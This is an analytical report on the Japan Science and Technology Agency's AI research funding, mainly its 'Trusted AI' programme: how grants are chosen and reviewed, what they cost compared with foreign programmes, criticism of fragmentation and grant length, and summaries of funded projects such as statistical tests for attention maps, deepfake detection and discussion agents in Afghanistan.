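# Japan Science and Technology Agency AI funding: track record, influence and criticism

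## How JST chooses and pays for AI research

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funds research on behalf of the Japanese government. It is a national research and development agency, a public corporation that is separate from the ministries but answers to a minister. JST answers to the head of the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), who evaluates it every year. In the evaluation for fiscal 2020, *国立研究開発法人科学技術振興機構の令和２年度における業務の実績に関する評価* (2021), the minister assessed JST separately on its research strategy, its research funding, its training of people and a fund that supports universities. AI grants are one part of that mandate. JST has managed most of them since 2016 as its share of a national AI project, and "trusted AI" has been one of the named goals since 2020.

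JST spends public money on goals that MEXT sets, and it pays under a research contract with the researcher's institution. According to JST's *FY2026 Strategic Basic Research Programs (CREST/PRESTO/ACT-X) Call for Research Proposals* (2026), an institution may lose the project if it cannot meet the audit rules for public funds or if its finances are very unstable. Researchers must follow the management policy of the person JST has put in charge of their field.

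JST's funding also differs from KAKENHI, the grants-in-aid that MEXT and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science give for academic research. JST's 2025–2026 brochure, *Strategic Basic Research Programs*, describes KAKENHI as "bottom-up", because it supports proposals that grow from researchers' own ideas, and JST's own programmes as "top-down". In practice, a researcher with an unusual idea about AI safety can apply to KAKENHI whatever the government's current priorities are, but can apply to JST's main programmes only if the idea fits a research area that is open to applications.

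### From a ministry's objective to an open call

The route to a grant starts at MEXT. The ministry sets a handful of strategic objectives each year, drawing on national science policy and on social and economic needs, and gives each one about three targets. "Trusted AI" was one of five objectives for 2020. The government had adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019 and an AI strategy three months later, and in MEXT's *Trusted AI* the ministry presented the objective as a way to carry them out. Its worries were those of the time: deep learning needed huge amounts of labelled data, gave results that people could not explain, could treat people unfairly and failed in unfamiliar cases. MEXT set three aims:

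1. New AI techniques that overcome current limits. JST later gave as examples systems that combine deep learning with logical inference, and systems that learn from the world around them without vast training data.
2. Reliable and safe AI systems. This covers explanations of an AI system's decisions, robustness when conditions change, and quality assurance for the whole system.
3. Trustworthy data, with support for human decisions. Here the work includes detecting faked or altered data and helping people reach decisions and agreement.

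JST began preparing before the objective was official. According to *令和2年度戦略的創造研究推進事業における新規発足研究領域及び研究総括の設定について* (2020), JST's account of how it set up that year's research areas, MEXT shared its draft thinking in October 2019. Fifty-five JST staff then interviewed 232 outside experts, counting repeats, across the full set of objectives. The formal notice came on 9 March 2020, JST's programme directors met on 27 March, and JST made its decision on 13 April. The official stage took only five weeks, and most of the consultation had clearly happened earlier. JST's strategy centre, CRDS, was also already promoting the theme. On 22 January, Fukushima (2020), in *人間中心社会に向けたAI研究開発の潮流*, presented safe, high-quality AI to the press as a possible Japanese strength.

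The programme directors, a committee of seven at the time, judge both the proposed research area and the research supervisor who will run it. A research area is the group of grants through which JST will pursue the objective. It has to serve that objective and look likely to attract many strong proposals. The supervisor needs foresight, management experience, the trust of colleagues and a reputation for fairness. For "Trusted AI" the directors approved two dedicated areas. They put one in CREST, JST's programme for teams, because defining and measuring the reliability of AI would need people from several disciplines. Its supervisor was Akiko Aizawa, a specialist in natural language processing at the National Institute of Informatics (NII). They put the other in PRESTO, the programme for individual researchers, and wanted it to bring together young researchers from different fields. Its supervisor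 was Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University, who works on data mining. From here on, "Trusted AI area" means the CREST area, "Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems".

### From a proposal to a contract

JST describes a research area as a virtual research institute, with the supervisor as its director. About ten advisers usually help the supervisor. Aizawa had twelve, most of them computer scientists and engineers, according to Aizawa (2022), *CREST「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究総括説明*, a briefing for applicants. JST's later midway report on the area, *CREST｢信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, praised the mix of technical people with experts in communications law and the philosophy of information, and said the area could use more advice on quality assurance for machine learning, research ethics and causal inference.

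The supervisor and advisers read the written proposals, interview a shortlist and choose. The Trusted AI area held three rounds, in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Applications for the last round closed on 7 June, with interviews planned for 3 August and research planned to start on 1 October, so a team could go from deadline to funded work in under four months. The area added no new projects after that round. The deadline fell almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ideas that came after ChatGPT could enter the area only through changes to existing projects.

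Under the current rules, a CREST proposal must meet all five criteria: fit with the area, originality and excellence, a sound plan and budget, a suitable team, and the ability of its leaders. Since fiscal 2026, JST has given more weight to international reach, though it does not require a foreign partner. A proposal that meets all the criteria can still be rejected, because the supervisor also considers the mix of projects in the area. In the Trusted AI area, Aizawa looked for a balance among work on social problems, cooperation between people and AI, basic principles, and shared technical foundations.

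Applicants largely decided what "trusted" meant. Aizawa told them that nearly any research in informatics could fall within the scope, then asked each team to define reliability for itself, explain how it would measure it, and say who would use the results. This suited a field that had not settled its terms, but the projects started without a shared measure of reliability, which makes it harder to judge how far the area as a whole has moved towards trusted AI.

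Until fiscal 2024, JST barred applicants with close ties to the supervisor from competing. They may now compete, and any supervisor or adviser with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. Under JST's rules, conflicts arise between co-authors, members of the same department, former teachers and students, and direct academic rivals. Such ties must be common in a specialised field within one country, so the new rule probably keeps some good applicants in the competition, but it also relies more on recusals.

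After selection, the lead researcher writes a plan for the full term and one for each year. The supervisor approves the plans, and can merge or link projects and revise their budgets while they run. JST then signs the contract and pays the direct costs of the research, plus up to 30% more for the institution's overheads. JST's *Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems*, the text of the last call for the area, limits direct costs to 300 million yen over 5.5 years, from October 2022 to March 2028. With overheads at the full 30%, a project at the limit would cost JST 390 million yen. The 2021 round had the same limit for projects running from October 2021 to March 2027, according to JST's *信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術*.

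### Who reviews the work

A CREST project of standard length has a midway review after about three years and a final review around its end. PRESTO and ACT-X projects have only the final review. The supervisor conducts each review with help from the advisers, most of whom also helped choose the project. They know the work well but have a stake in its success, so a favourable project review from JST is weaker evidence than the same verdict from an outside panel.

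Whole research areas also have their own reviews, which assess the supervisor among others. The supervisor still provides the initial material. For the midway review of the Trusted AI area, Aizawa (2025) described the area in *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料*.

The calls for the Trusted AI area set out no stage gates, which are planned checkpoints where only the stronger projects receive further funding. JST uses them in its carbon-neutrality programme, ALCA-Next, which starts many small projects and then concentrates money on a few. Applicants in the Trusted AI area had to name a milestone for the third year, about when the midway review falls. CREST supervisors may add gates, and they can also speed up, redirect or stop a project while it is running. Unless the supervisor stepped in, a team could expect to keep its grant for the full term, which gives more security than a gated programme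 but puts less pressure on weak projects.

### The programmes and their limits

Three programmes share the rules above. The terms in the table are those of the 2026 call, and the amounts leave out overheads.

| Programme (founded) | Recipient | Longest term | Direct costs per project | New projects per area in each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST (1995) | Research team | 5.5 years | 150–500 million yen | 3–8 |
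| PRESTO (1991) | Individual researcher | 3.5 years | 30–40 million yen | About 10 |
| ACT-X (2019) | Early-career researcher or graduate student | 2.5 years, with up to one more for selected projects | 4.5–6 million yen, and up to 10 million in the extra phase | Up to about 30 |

Individual areas can set their own limits. The Trusted AI area's limit of 300 million yen is near the middle of the CREST range and comes to about 55 million yen a year for a whole team. The related PRESTO area had a limit of 40 million yen over 3.5 years (JST, *信頼されるAIの基盤技術*), or roughly 11 million a year for one researcher. An ACT-X grant at the top of its basic range is worth 2.4 million a year, enough to start on an idea but not to hire a group. The largest grants in this family come from ERATO, which gives a single research director up to 1.2 billion yen.

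Three more JST programmes matter for AI and lie outside the call that sets these terms:

- RISTEX, the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society, pays for research on how technology and society affect each other. Formally it belongs to the same family as CREST, but the rules on research areas and supervisors exempt it.
- Mirai (未来社会創造事業) supports projects such as Engineerable AI, which Fuyuki Ishikawa leads at NII. NII (2023) described work in that project by teams from NII and Kyushu University on AI that recognises images.
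- Moonshot has far longer horizons. A government council under the prime minister chose its first six goals in January 2020, all for 2050, and JST manages the one on AI robots. Jiji Press' *政府、2050年までにAIロボ開発 「ムーンショット目標」を選定* (2020) put the plan for all six at a little over 100 billion yen in five years.

The choice of programme affects what a researcher can attempt. A CREST team can include lawyers and philosophers alongside engineers, as the Trusted AI call recommended. A PRESTO researcher runs an individual project with at most two other researchers and five assistants, and relies on area meetings once or twice a year for contact with other fields.

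### AI programmes from 2016 to 2026

JST runs most of its AI areas as one group, the AIP Network Laboratory. This is its half of MEXT's AIP Project on AI, big data, connected devices and cybersecurity; the other half is a research centre at RIKEN, a national research institute. In fiscal 2025 the group held 19 research areas, some of them mainly about mathematics or biology. The main dates are these:

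- **2016:** MEXT starts the AIP Project. It also sets the objective for an earlier CREST area on core AI technologies, which its supervisor described in Etoh (2021), in *研究領域中間評価 CREST研究領域「イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化」*. RISTEX opens Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE), its research area on AI and society, which runs to fiscal 2023.
- **2019:** JST founds ACT-X.
- **2020:** The government chooses the Moonshot goals. MEXT sets the "Trusted AI" objective, and JST opens the CREST and PRESTO areas under it, along with an ACT-X area on using AI across academic fields.
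- **2021 and 2022:** The Trusted AI area holds its second and last calls.
- **2024:** JST opens a PRESTO area on AI and robotics in the research process, and ACT-X areas on computing infrastructure for AI and on life science and information. It also founds CRONOS, a programme for information and communication technology.
- **2025:** MEXT sets an objective on a safe and comfortable society in which humans and AI live and work together, and another on intelligent systems that adapt to real environments. JST announced both ahead of that year's call. Each has one CREST area and one PRESTO area.
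- **2026:** MEXT names none of its five new objectives for AI, as the list that JST circulated shows. The AI areas of 2024 and 2025 remain open to proposals, and JST launches ARiSE, a programme for using AI in scientific research.

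## How much JST spends on AI, for how long and on how many projects

JST has published project-by-project accounts for its Trusted AI area, which drew 128 applications between 2020 and 2022. The area's supervisor and advisers interviewed 31 of the teams and chose 12 projects, or 9% of the applications. Aizawa put the cost of those projects at 3,729 million yen over their full terms, including planned spending for work still under way in November 2024. That is about 311 million yen per project, or 57 million a year over 5.5 years.

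*Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) equates 1 trillion yen with $6.2 billion, or about 161 yen to the dollar. At that rate, the whole area costs $23 million and an average project costs $1.9 million, or about $350,000 a year. The yen was much stronger in 2020, so the early grants were worth more in dollars than they would be at this rate.

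Eleven of the 12 projects cost between 288 and 321 million yen. The other, Takayuki Ito's work on software agents that help large groups reach agreement, cost 387 million. These totals probably leave out overheads, since most are close to the area's limit of 300 million yen for direct costs. Adding the full 30% for overheads would bring the area's total to about 4.85 billion yen, or $30 million.

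Aizawa expected teams to have trouble hiring, so committed nearly all the money at the start and kept only 16 million yen in reserve. Teams that needed more had to ask JST during its regular budget reviews, and JST granted them another 111 million yen over four years.

### Why JST's AI total is missing

JST does not publish a total for its AI spending. The government accounts for spending by ministry and programme, so its AI budget has no separate line for JST. According to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the initial AI budget rose from 196.9 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 502.7 billion in fiscal 2026. The total excludes programmes whose AI share officials could not separate.

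The nearest thing to a JST figure is the budget for the AIP Project, which JST shares with RIKEN. These are the main lines, in billions of yen:

| Line in the initial budget | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | JST's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All government AI spending | 196.9 | 502.7 | No figure |
| AIP Project | 10.55 or 11.2 | 12.2 | Shared with RIKEN; no split given |
| CRONOS | 1.3 | 2.0 | All, for information and communication technology in general |
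| RISTEX research programme | 1.7 | 1.4 | All, for every kind of technology |
| JST's strategic basic research | 43.8 | 44.1 | All, for every field of science |

The Cabinet Office gave the lower figure for the AIP Project in 2025 and MEXT gave the higher one, and neither explained the difference. Adding up the table would count the Trusted AI grants twice, because they belong to both the AIP Project and strategic basic research, for which MEXT planned the 44.1 billion yen in 2026. The sum would also omit Moonshot's AI work.

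The Trusted AI area is the only one whose share of AI spending can be roughly estimated. All 12 of its projects were running in fiscal 2025, and at their average rate they would have cost about 680 million yen that year. This is around 6% of the AIP Project and 0.3% of the government's AI budget.

The shares for 2026 look much smaller because of one subsidy. The industry ministry is putting 387.3 billion yen, 77% of that year's AI budget, into a Japanese model for controlling robots. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026), a Jiji Press report, names the recipient as Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and others. The project runs for five years, and Chen put the possible total at 1 trillion yen. The AIP Project's share of the AI budget fell from over 5% to 2.4%, even though its own funding grew that year. Without the subsidy, its 2026 share would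 be about 11%.

Noetra's first-year subsidy alone is more than 100 times the cost of the Trusted AI area. Training a large model and supporting a university team are very different expenses, so this ratio doesn't show how much Japan values trust relative to capability. Industrial subsidies in other countries are a better comparison for Noetra.

JST's grants leave out a good deal of Japan's spending on trustworthy AI, some of which comes from supplementary budgets. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget added 438 billion yen for AI, according to the Cabinet Office. This included 4.69 billion yen for MEXT's project on the transparency and reliability of generative models, which supports a research centre at NII and is separate from JST's grants. That single top-up was larger than the listed cost of the Trusted AI area.

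### How JST compares with foreign funders

National totals can be compared only loosely because they cover different work. NSTC's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), from the White House's science council, separates "core" AI research from work in other fields that also involves AI. The AIP Project combines AI with big data and cybersecurity and leaves out AI research funded under KAKENHI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has in recent years put its AI spending at more than $700 million a year, while the AIP Project's 12.2 billion yen is about $76 million. The gap is wide even after allowing for the larger US population, though the omission of KAKENHI grants exaggerates it.

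European and Chinese spending is harder to compare with JST's. The European Commission has long cited €1 billion a year for AI from Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe programme together, but Digital Europe mostly funds putting technology into use. China's National Natural Science Foundation classes AI as a discipline within information science, so a count of grants in that discipline would leave out much of the AI work in medicine or materials. JST's AI group includes some similar work.

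Single programmes on trustworthy AI are easier to set side by side:

- In 2023 NSF and the US standards institute NIST announced $20 million for TRAILS, a university institute on trustworthy AI in law and society, over five years.
- UK Research and Innovation announced £31 million, roughly $40 million, for Responsible AI UK in the same year. RAi UK (2025) describes school materials, fellowships and policy work alongside research, so only part of that sum is comparable.
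- The UK's AI Security Institute opened a fund for alignment research in 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million.

The Trusted AI area, at $23–30 million, is similar in size to these programmes. However, JST divides the money among 12 teams over seven and a half years, while TRAILS is one institute with a five-year budget. The larger difference is probably in how many programmes each country can afford. NSF has funded more than two dozen AI institutes, most of them on subjects other than trustworthy AI.

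### ARiSE and the turn to AI for science

JST's newest AI programme, ARiSE, is much bigger. *AI for Scienceによる科学研究革新プログラムについて* (MEXT, 2026) reports that the ministry gave it 32 billion yen from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget to develop AI for scientific research. Over the planned two and a half years, that is nearly 13 billion yen a year, slightly more than the entire AIP Project.

JST announced the first round of ARiSE projects on 29 September 2026 in *AI for Science革新的研究推進事業（ARiSE）新規採択課題の決定について* (2026). It chose 31 projects from 203 applications (15%). Twelve pursue targets that MEXT set in advance: faster development of materials, AI models for biology and drug design, and AI agents that run large research facilities. The other 19 are "international/convergence" projects, open to any field of science.

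JST's *AI to Redesign Scientific Exploration (ARiSE) Program Call for Proposals Application Guideline* (2026) sets limits of 1–3 billion yen, including overheads, for each project on MEXT's targets. At those limits, the 12 projects would cost 22 billion yen. The largest awards drew few applicants, probably because MEXT had limited this part of the programme to work that teams had already prepared or begun to test. One of the two 3-billion-yen targets had a single applicant, who won, and the other had three. A 3-billion-yen award is worth about 80% of what JST listed for all 12 Trusted AI projects.

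The international projects are a closer match. JST planned about 20 at up to 200 million yen each, or 4 billion in total, and the 19 it chose would cost 3.8 billion at that limit. This is roughly equal to the Trusted AI area's 3.7 billion, although the ARiSE figure includes overheads and the Trusted AI figure probably does not. Without overheads, an international project gets about 62 million yen a year, against 57 million for a Trusted AI team, but for less than half as long. JST may raise an ARiSE project's budget to as much as 650 million yen if the work needs it, either from the start or after about a year of progress.

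These sums suggest that JST's funding now gives much higher priority to using AI in science than to making AI trustworthy, though neither MEXT nor JST has described the change as a trade-off between the two. JST's plan for fiscal 2026 also supports this reading, with a heading for AI-driven research that was absent from the same part of the previous year's plan, as does MEXT's cut of 0.3 billion yen to the RISTEX programme.

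MEXT's draft *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について* (June 2026), however, argues that Japan must be able to understand AI and secure its safety and reliability, as well as use it. The draft includes trust research in the strategy but does not yet give it a budget. The two aims also overlap. One Trusted AI team develops statistical tests for findings that AI produces, and ARiSE's users will need such tests.

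### Whether the funding is fragmented

Most people who have raised this problem work with JST or sit on its panels, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The best-documented complaint is that teams in the Trusted AI area did not cooperate enough. In November 2023, the area's advisers told Aizawa that some projects had no real links with the others, and that some teams had not even connected their own subgroups. In response, she twice put project leaders and advisers into mixed groups in 2024 to compare what each team meant by trusted AI. The midway panel still found cooperation within the area not fully sufficient, though it noted that the area had started during the pandemic. The criticism looks sound, since the advisers and the panel both made it despite having reason to be kind to the programme.

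It is less clear that the programmes themselves are fragmented. JST ran three on trust at the same time: the CREST area, the PRESTO area and a RISTEX programme on trust in digital society. They had different purposes, so they did not necessarily duplicate each other's research. The midway panel did not call for a merger but asked the Trusted AI area to build links with RISTEX, because public acceptance is central to the area's subject.

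A third complaint applies to more than JST. In its final review of HITE, the earlier programme on AI and society, RISTEX's evaluation committee warned in April 2024 of a "silo effect". The boom in generative AI had led many Japanese organisations to start their own research, with few ties between them. The committee argued that RISTEX should therefore keep funding the subject, since HITE had brought scattered researchers together. The warning is poor evidence that JST caused the silos, and if anything the committee credited JST with reducing them.

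In July 2026, MEXT listed AIP, CRONOS, the generative AI centre and several other programmes together. The list shows how many sources of funding a researcher might approach, but finding out whether any two programmes fund the same work would require comparing their projects.

JST tries to counter fragmentation mainly through the AIP Network Laboratory, which groups most of its AI areas. The laboratory runs joint workshops with European computer scientists, in which two JST areas took part in 2021, eight in 2023 and five in 2024. It also gives young researchers small awards for their own projects. Members of the Trusted AI area won 47 of these from 2021 to 2024, more than members of any other area. Aizawa credited the laboratory with events that no area could have organised alone. Senior researchers also carry ideas between programmes. Ichiro Takeuchi, for example, leads a Trusted AI project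 and supervises a newer PRESTO area on AI and robots in research.

The joint seminars did less to connect JST's two main programmes on trusted AI. The Trusted AI area held 12 introductory talks between 2021 and 2024 and opened them to PRESTO researchers, who accounted for only 33 of the 431 attendances. No PRESTO researchers came to two of the talks. Fukushima, of JST's strategy centre, later organised seminars for all three trust programmes on what other disciplines had learned about trust. The Trusted AI teams used the recordings to prepare their group discussions, which seems a more practical form of contact.

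A better defence of JST is that a young field needs many projects. No one in 2020 knew which approach to trusted AI would matter after ChatGPT, and a single large project could have taken the wrong approach. MEXT openly applies this reasoning in SPReAD, a companion to ARiSE with 5 billion yen for about 1,000 projects in any field. Because early ideas are hard to rank, SPReAD's reviewers reject weak proposals and then draw lots as part of the selection. This is a good argument for funding different approaches, but it does not excuse teams for failing to talk to each other, because the benefit of having many projects depends on someone comparing their results.

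Aizawa wrote in 2025 that AI research now raises too many problems for one area to cover, and that MEXT should plan for stronger links between areas when it sets new objectives.

### Whether the grants are too short

CREST grants are not short by international standards. A Trusted AI team gets 5.5 years, while the main European Research Council grants last up to five. NSF's core computer science programmes have typically offered up to three years for small projects and four for medium ones, and the National Natural Science Foundation of China gives four years in its general programme. PRESTO's 3.5 years is also within the normal range.

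This criticism fits the newer programmes better. ARiSE projects will run from October 2026 to March 2029, and a SPReAD grant pays up to 5 million yen for about six months, with no money for salaries. MEXT defends SPReAD's speed by arguing that AI tools change too quickly for ordinary funding. Six months may be enough to test an existing model or try an idea, but it is too short to train a doctoral student, and even ARiSE's 2.5 years is tight for that. Both programmes depend on supplementary budgets, which may partly explain their short terms, though MEXT does not give this as a reason.

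JST's reviewers have worried more about what happens when the money ends. The HITE committee asked for continued funding, and for rules that would let RISTEX extend or reorganise projects as technology changed. HITE had finished choosing projects before generative AI took off, and most of them had ended by the time its effects were clear. A longer fixed term would have helped only in part, because the programme also needed a way to add money or redirect projects late. Aizawa asked funders not to press for quick results while Japan builds up its researchers and basic science, but she did not call the CREST term too short.

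The Trusted AI area has no general arrangement for renewal. The planned terms of its first five projects ended in March 2026, and those of the last three will end in March 2028. A new CREST area on people and AI living and working together, led by Kiyoshi Izumi, is close enough in subject for some of the research to continue, but teams must compete for its grants with new proposals. JST's *科学技術振興機構（ＪＳＴ）の戦略的創造研究推進事業 2026 年度研究提案募集に関するお知らせ* (2026) also announced a joint call with France's national research agency for that area.

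Some teams will manage it, or find money elsewhere. Isao Echizen's team, which works on detecting fake media, had won places in four other national projects by early 2025. Teams doing basic research have less to offer a ministry with an urgent problem and are the most likely to break up between grants.

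## What JST-funded AI researchers produced

According to JST's midway review, the 12 teams in the Trusted AI area had published 530 refereed papers internationally and 46 in Japan, won 128 awards and filed six patent applications by early 2025. The review also lists 456 press releases and media appearances, and almost every team has put software or data online. The review panel rated the area "excellent" (優れている).

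That is about 44 international papers per team, but the review has no comparison group, so it can't show how much JST's money added. JST funded only 9% of applicants, and researchers who win such a competition would probably have published a good deal anyway. The 19 teams that JST interviewed and turned down would have made a fair comparison.

The totals also hide large differences between teams. Aizawa credited Isao Echizen's team, which works on deepfakes, with 172 refereed papers, about 30% of the area's total. Echizen's team and Masataka Goto's, which builds music recommendation services, account for 432 of the 456 media items, so the press coverage reflects the appeal of deepfakes and pop music more than the work of the area as a whole.

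JST convened the panel, and its report doesn't name the members or explain the grading scale, so readers can't tell how many grades lie above or below "excellent". The reviews of single projects do name their evaluators. For the first five projects, JST lists only Aizawa and her advisers, who met in October 2023, so their verdicts leave out almost half of the work. The evaluators still made some criticisms. They told Takayuki Ito's team to define what makes an agreement "better" and to measure it objectively, and asked Kensaku Mori's team, which works on surgical robots, for measures of how trustworthy its system is.

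### Testing what an AI system finds

Ichiro Takeuchi's team at Nagoya University works on a statistical problem that affects any science that uses AI to look for patterns. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of the cases where there is nothing to find, but only if the researcher picked the pattern before looking at the data. If a model searches ten independent patterns in pure noise and reports the strongest, that pattern has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing the test.

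Selective inference corrects this by taking the search into account. Suppose each of the ten patterns has a score that follows the standard normal distribution when there is no real effect. The strongest pattern scores 2.2 and the runner-up 2.0. An ordinary two-sided test gives the strongest pattern a p-value of 0.028, which looks significant. But that pattern was selected because it beat the runner-up's 2.0, and 61% of chance scores beyond 2.0 are also beyond 2.2, so the corrected p-value is 0.61. If it had scored 3.5 against the same runner-up, the corrected p-value would be 0.01, so a strong effect can still be significant.

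The team applied the idea to vision transformers, neural networks that cut an image into patches and learn how much weight to give each one. Researchers can turn these weights into an attention map, which shows the parts of the image the model weighted most heavily. A doctor might take a highlighted area of a brain scan as evidence of a tumour. However, the model selected that area from the same scan, so an ordinary test of whether the area is unusual has the same flaw as the test of the best of ten patterns.

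Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, corrected for the model's choice in four steps:

1. They treat the image as true pixel values plus Gaussian noise, and define the attention region as every pixel whose attention score is above a threshold.
2. The null hypothesis is that the true average brightness is the same inside and outside the region. The test statistic, T, is the observed difference divided by its standard deviation.
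3. They compare T only with the values it could take in images where the model would have picked the same region. In symbols, the p-value is P(|T| > |T observed|, given the same region). They also hold fixed everything in the image that is statistically independent of T, which leaves a single number, z, free to vary.
4. They move z along a line in small steps, run the model on each resulting image, and keep the values of z that produce the same region. If there is no real difference, z follows a normal distribution restricted to those values. The p-value is the share of that distribution at least as far from zero as the observed result.

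When there is no real difference, this p-value falls below 5% exactly 5% of the time, whichever region the model picks. The fourth step was the hard part because earlier methods, built for simpler networks, relied on outputs that change in straight-line pieces, and attention's outputs do not. The team instead searches in fine steps where some pixel is close to the threshold and in coarser steps elsewhere. The error approaches zero as the steps get finer, but the working version sets their size by rules of thumb, which the researchers warn may not suit every transformer.

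In simulations with 1,000 pure-noise images per setting, the new test kept false alarms within 5% for every image size and model size. The ordinary test did not, and neither did a permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate what chance would produce. A Bonferroni correction, which allows for every region the model might have picked, also controlled false alarms but missed far more real differences. The team then used 1,880 brain images, half of them with tumours. For one tumour-free image, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.000 and the new test gave 0.801. For an image with a tumour, both gave 0.000.

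The test shows only whether a region really differs in brightness from the rest of the image, which is narrower than "trustworthy attention" might suggest. It can't confirm that the region is medically important or that the model based its diagnosis on it. Still, the team gave a precise guarantee and tested it, which is rare in a field where many explanations of AI decisions only look plausible. Aizawa says the team has since extended the method to diffusion models, which generate images, and has joint research projects with companies on quality assurance.

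The paper also shows why it is hard to count outputs by programme. Shiraishi and colleagues acknowledge support from two CREST grants, KAKENHI, Moonshot, another JST grant, RIKEN and the industrial research agency NEDO. Each funder could reasonably list the paper among its results.

### Explaining language models and detecting fakes

Kentaro Inui's team set out in 2020 to build AI that explains its judgements in words, as a person would. Large language models soon produced fluent explanations, but these may not match what the model did. The team therefore added research on how models store facts, what their different parts do, and whether their written reasoning matches their internal computation.

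*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), which Inui co-wrote, examined the last of these questions using multi-step arithmetic problems. The researchers used probes, simple models trained to extract an answer from a language model's internal state. If a probe could find the final answer before the model had written anything, the written steps would play no part in reaching it. They found that the models computed their answers step by step as they wrote. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check a model by reading its reasoning, though most real questions lack the clear intermediate answers that arithmetic has.

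Inui's team also continued its original plan and built Neural DTS, a prototype that connects a neural network to a prover for higher-order logic so that formal proof can support a conclusion. In online experiments on misinformation, the team found that more people than expected avoided fact-checks of false claims they believed. The 2023 evaluators praised the academic results but found too little connection between the work on reasoning and the work on communication.

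Echizen's team at NII produced the area's clearest commercial result, a program called SYNTHETIQ VISION that automatically detects fake faces in images and video. The team creates convincing fake video, audio and text, and develops ways to detect them and make them harmless. JST reported that the team held a basic patent on the detection method and had sold licences to Japanese companies, which led to the first commercial service of its kind in Japan. The licences are good evidence of demand, but they don't show how well the program works, and JST's reviews give no detection rates. Accuracy on older fakes would also be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, because the generators keep improving.

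### Discussion agents in Afghanistan and Indonesia

The software agents from Ito's team join online discussions and prompt people for ideas. The team has run four social experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan, with 20 to 200 people in each. It kept its discussion platform running during the fall of Kabul in August 2021, hid users' names for their safety, and passed what people wrote to UN-Habitat, the UN agency for human settlements.

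The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024). The trial put 128 Afghans in groups of four, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. A quarter of the participants held their discussions without a conversational agent, and the rest had one of three versions. The groups talked live for two hours about Afghanistan's frozen assets, then spent three days drafting a policy on informal settlements. Before the discussions and after each stage, participants rated how close a relationship they would accept with someone from another ethnic group, on a scale from marriage to exclusion from the country.

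People in groups with an agent offered more ideas, wrote longer opinions and showed a larger fall in prejudice and anxiety than people in groups without one. An earlier study, *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* (Hadfi, Okuhara and colleagues, 2023), found that an agent also changed how much men and women contributed when 240 Afghans discussed the fall of Kabul.

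The trial is a serious test in a place where such research is hard to do, but it is small. Only eight groups had no agent, and people in the same group influence each other, so the 128 participants provide less information than 128 independent people would. The groups with and without an agent may also have differed in prejudice from the start (p = 0.07). All the participants spoke English, had a degree and were between 23 and 37, and the last measurement came right after the three-day discussion. The results support a short-term effect on educated young adults, but a longer study would be needed to show that the effect lasts. Ito's start-up, AGREEBIT, already sells the platform to local governments, schools and companies.

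### Repairing a neural network

Fuyuki Ishikawa's Engineerable AI project, which JST funded through Mirai rather than the Trusted AI area, deals with the common problem that fixing one error in an AI system can cause others. If a car's image-recognition system mistakes pedestrians for motorcyclists, engineers usually collect more pictures of pedestrians and retrain the network. But retraining changes millions of parameters, so the system may then fail on objects it used to recognise.

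The NII team's method is more like debugging ordinary software. It sorts the errors into types, such as "pedestrian taken for motorcyclist" or "train taken for bus", narrows down the parameters behind each type, and searches for changes to those parameters that correct the error. It then combines the repairs, giving more weight to errors that could cause a serious accident. Kyushu University added a way to change the network's structure as well as its parameters. With Fujitsu, NII used records of earlier training to limit the damage a repair does elsewhere.

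In 2023 JST and its partners reported a trial of a repair method on a prototype safety benchmark they had designed with people from the car industry. The trial covered 12 types of error at three levels of risk. The method could repair several types at once, which earlier techniques had struggled to do. It reduces the risk of new errors but does not rule them out, since engineers can only check a repair against the cases they have.

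JST's final review gave the project an A, again using the word "excellent". The reviewers accepted its demonstrations in driving and in medical imaging, where it aimed to help non-specialists spot unusual lesions. They wanted faster work on regulatory approval for the medical products and on practical tools for engineers.

### What individual grants yielded

PRESTO's trusted AI area produced more varied results. JST held final reviews of the 11 first-round grants in December 2023. Ayumi Igarashi proved results on how to fairly divide items that can't be split, and turned them into an app for sharing housework that drew more than 10,000 visits. Masaaki Nishino studied systems in which a separate checker blocks outputs known to be wrong, and proved that adding the checker need not make the model's predictions worse. Satoshi Nishida scanned the brains of about 60 people to study their bias against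 AI-generated images.

Satoshi Hara's grant had the broadest aim: a two-way exchange in which a model explains itself and a user corrects it. He produced three main results:

- **Explanation by example.** A model can justify a decision by pointing to similar cases in its training data, but "similar" needs a definition. Hara's answer uses gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce its error on a given case. If the gradients for two cases point in nearly the same direction, the model treats the cases alike.
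- **Stable correction.** Decision trees can change a great deal when someone fixes a few training records and retrains them. Hara developed a method that limits this, so that a small correction has a small effect.
- **Tuning without a central computer.** He devised an efficient way for separate machines to choose a model's settings together when none of them is in charge.

These are useful parts of the exchange that Hara proposed, but the review mentions no trial in which users corrected a model through it. Work on the first result may also have begun before the grant. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, which Hara co-wrote, compares ways of measuring similarity on image and text data. It dates from June 2020, only two months after JST approved the area.

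All 11 reviews were favorable. Hara's reviewers expected him to become a world leader in machine learning, and several other reviews ended similarly. The area's supervisor and advisers were again the only evaluators, and they included Ishikawa and Hisashi Kashima, who led JST projects of their own. The reviews are a good guide to what each researcher did, but because they praise everyone, they are little help in telling strong projects from weaker ones.

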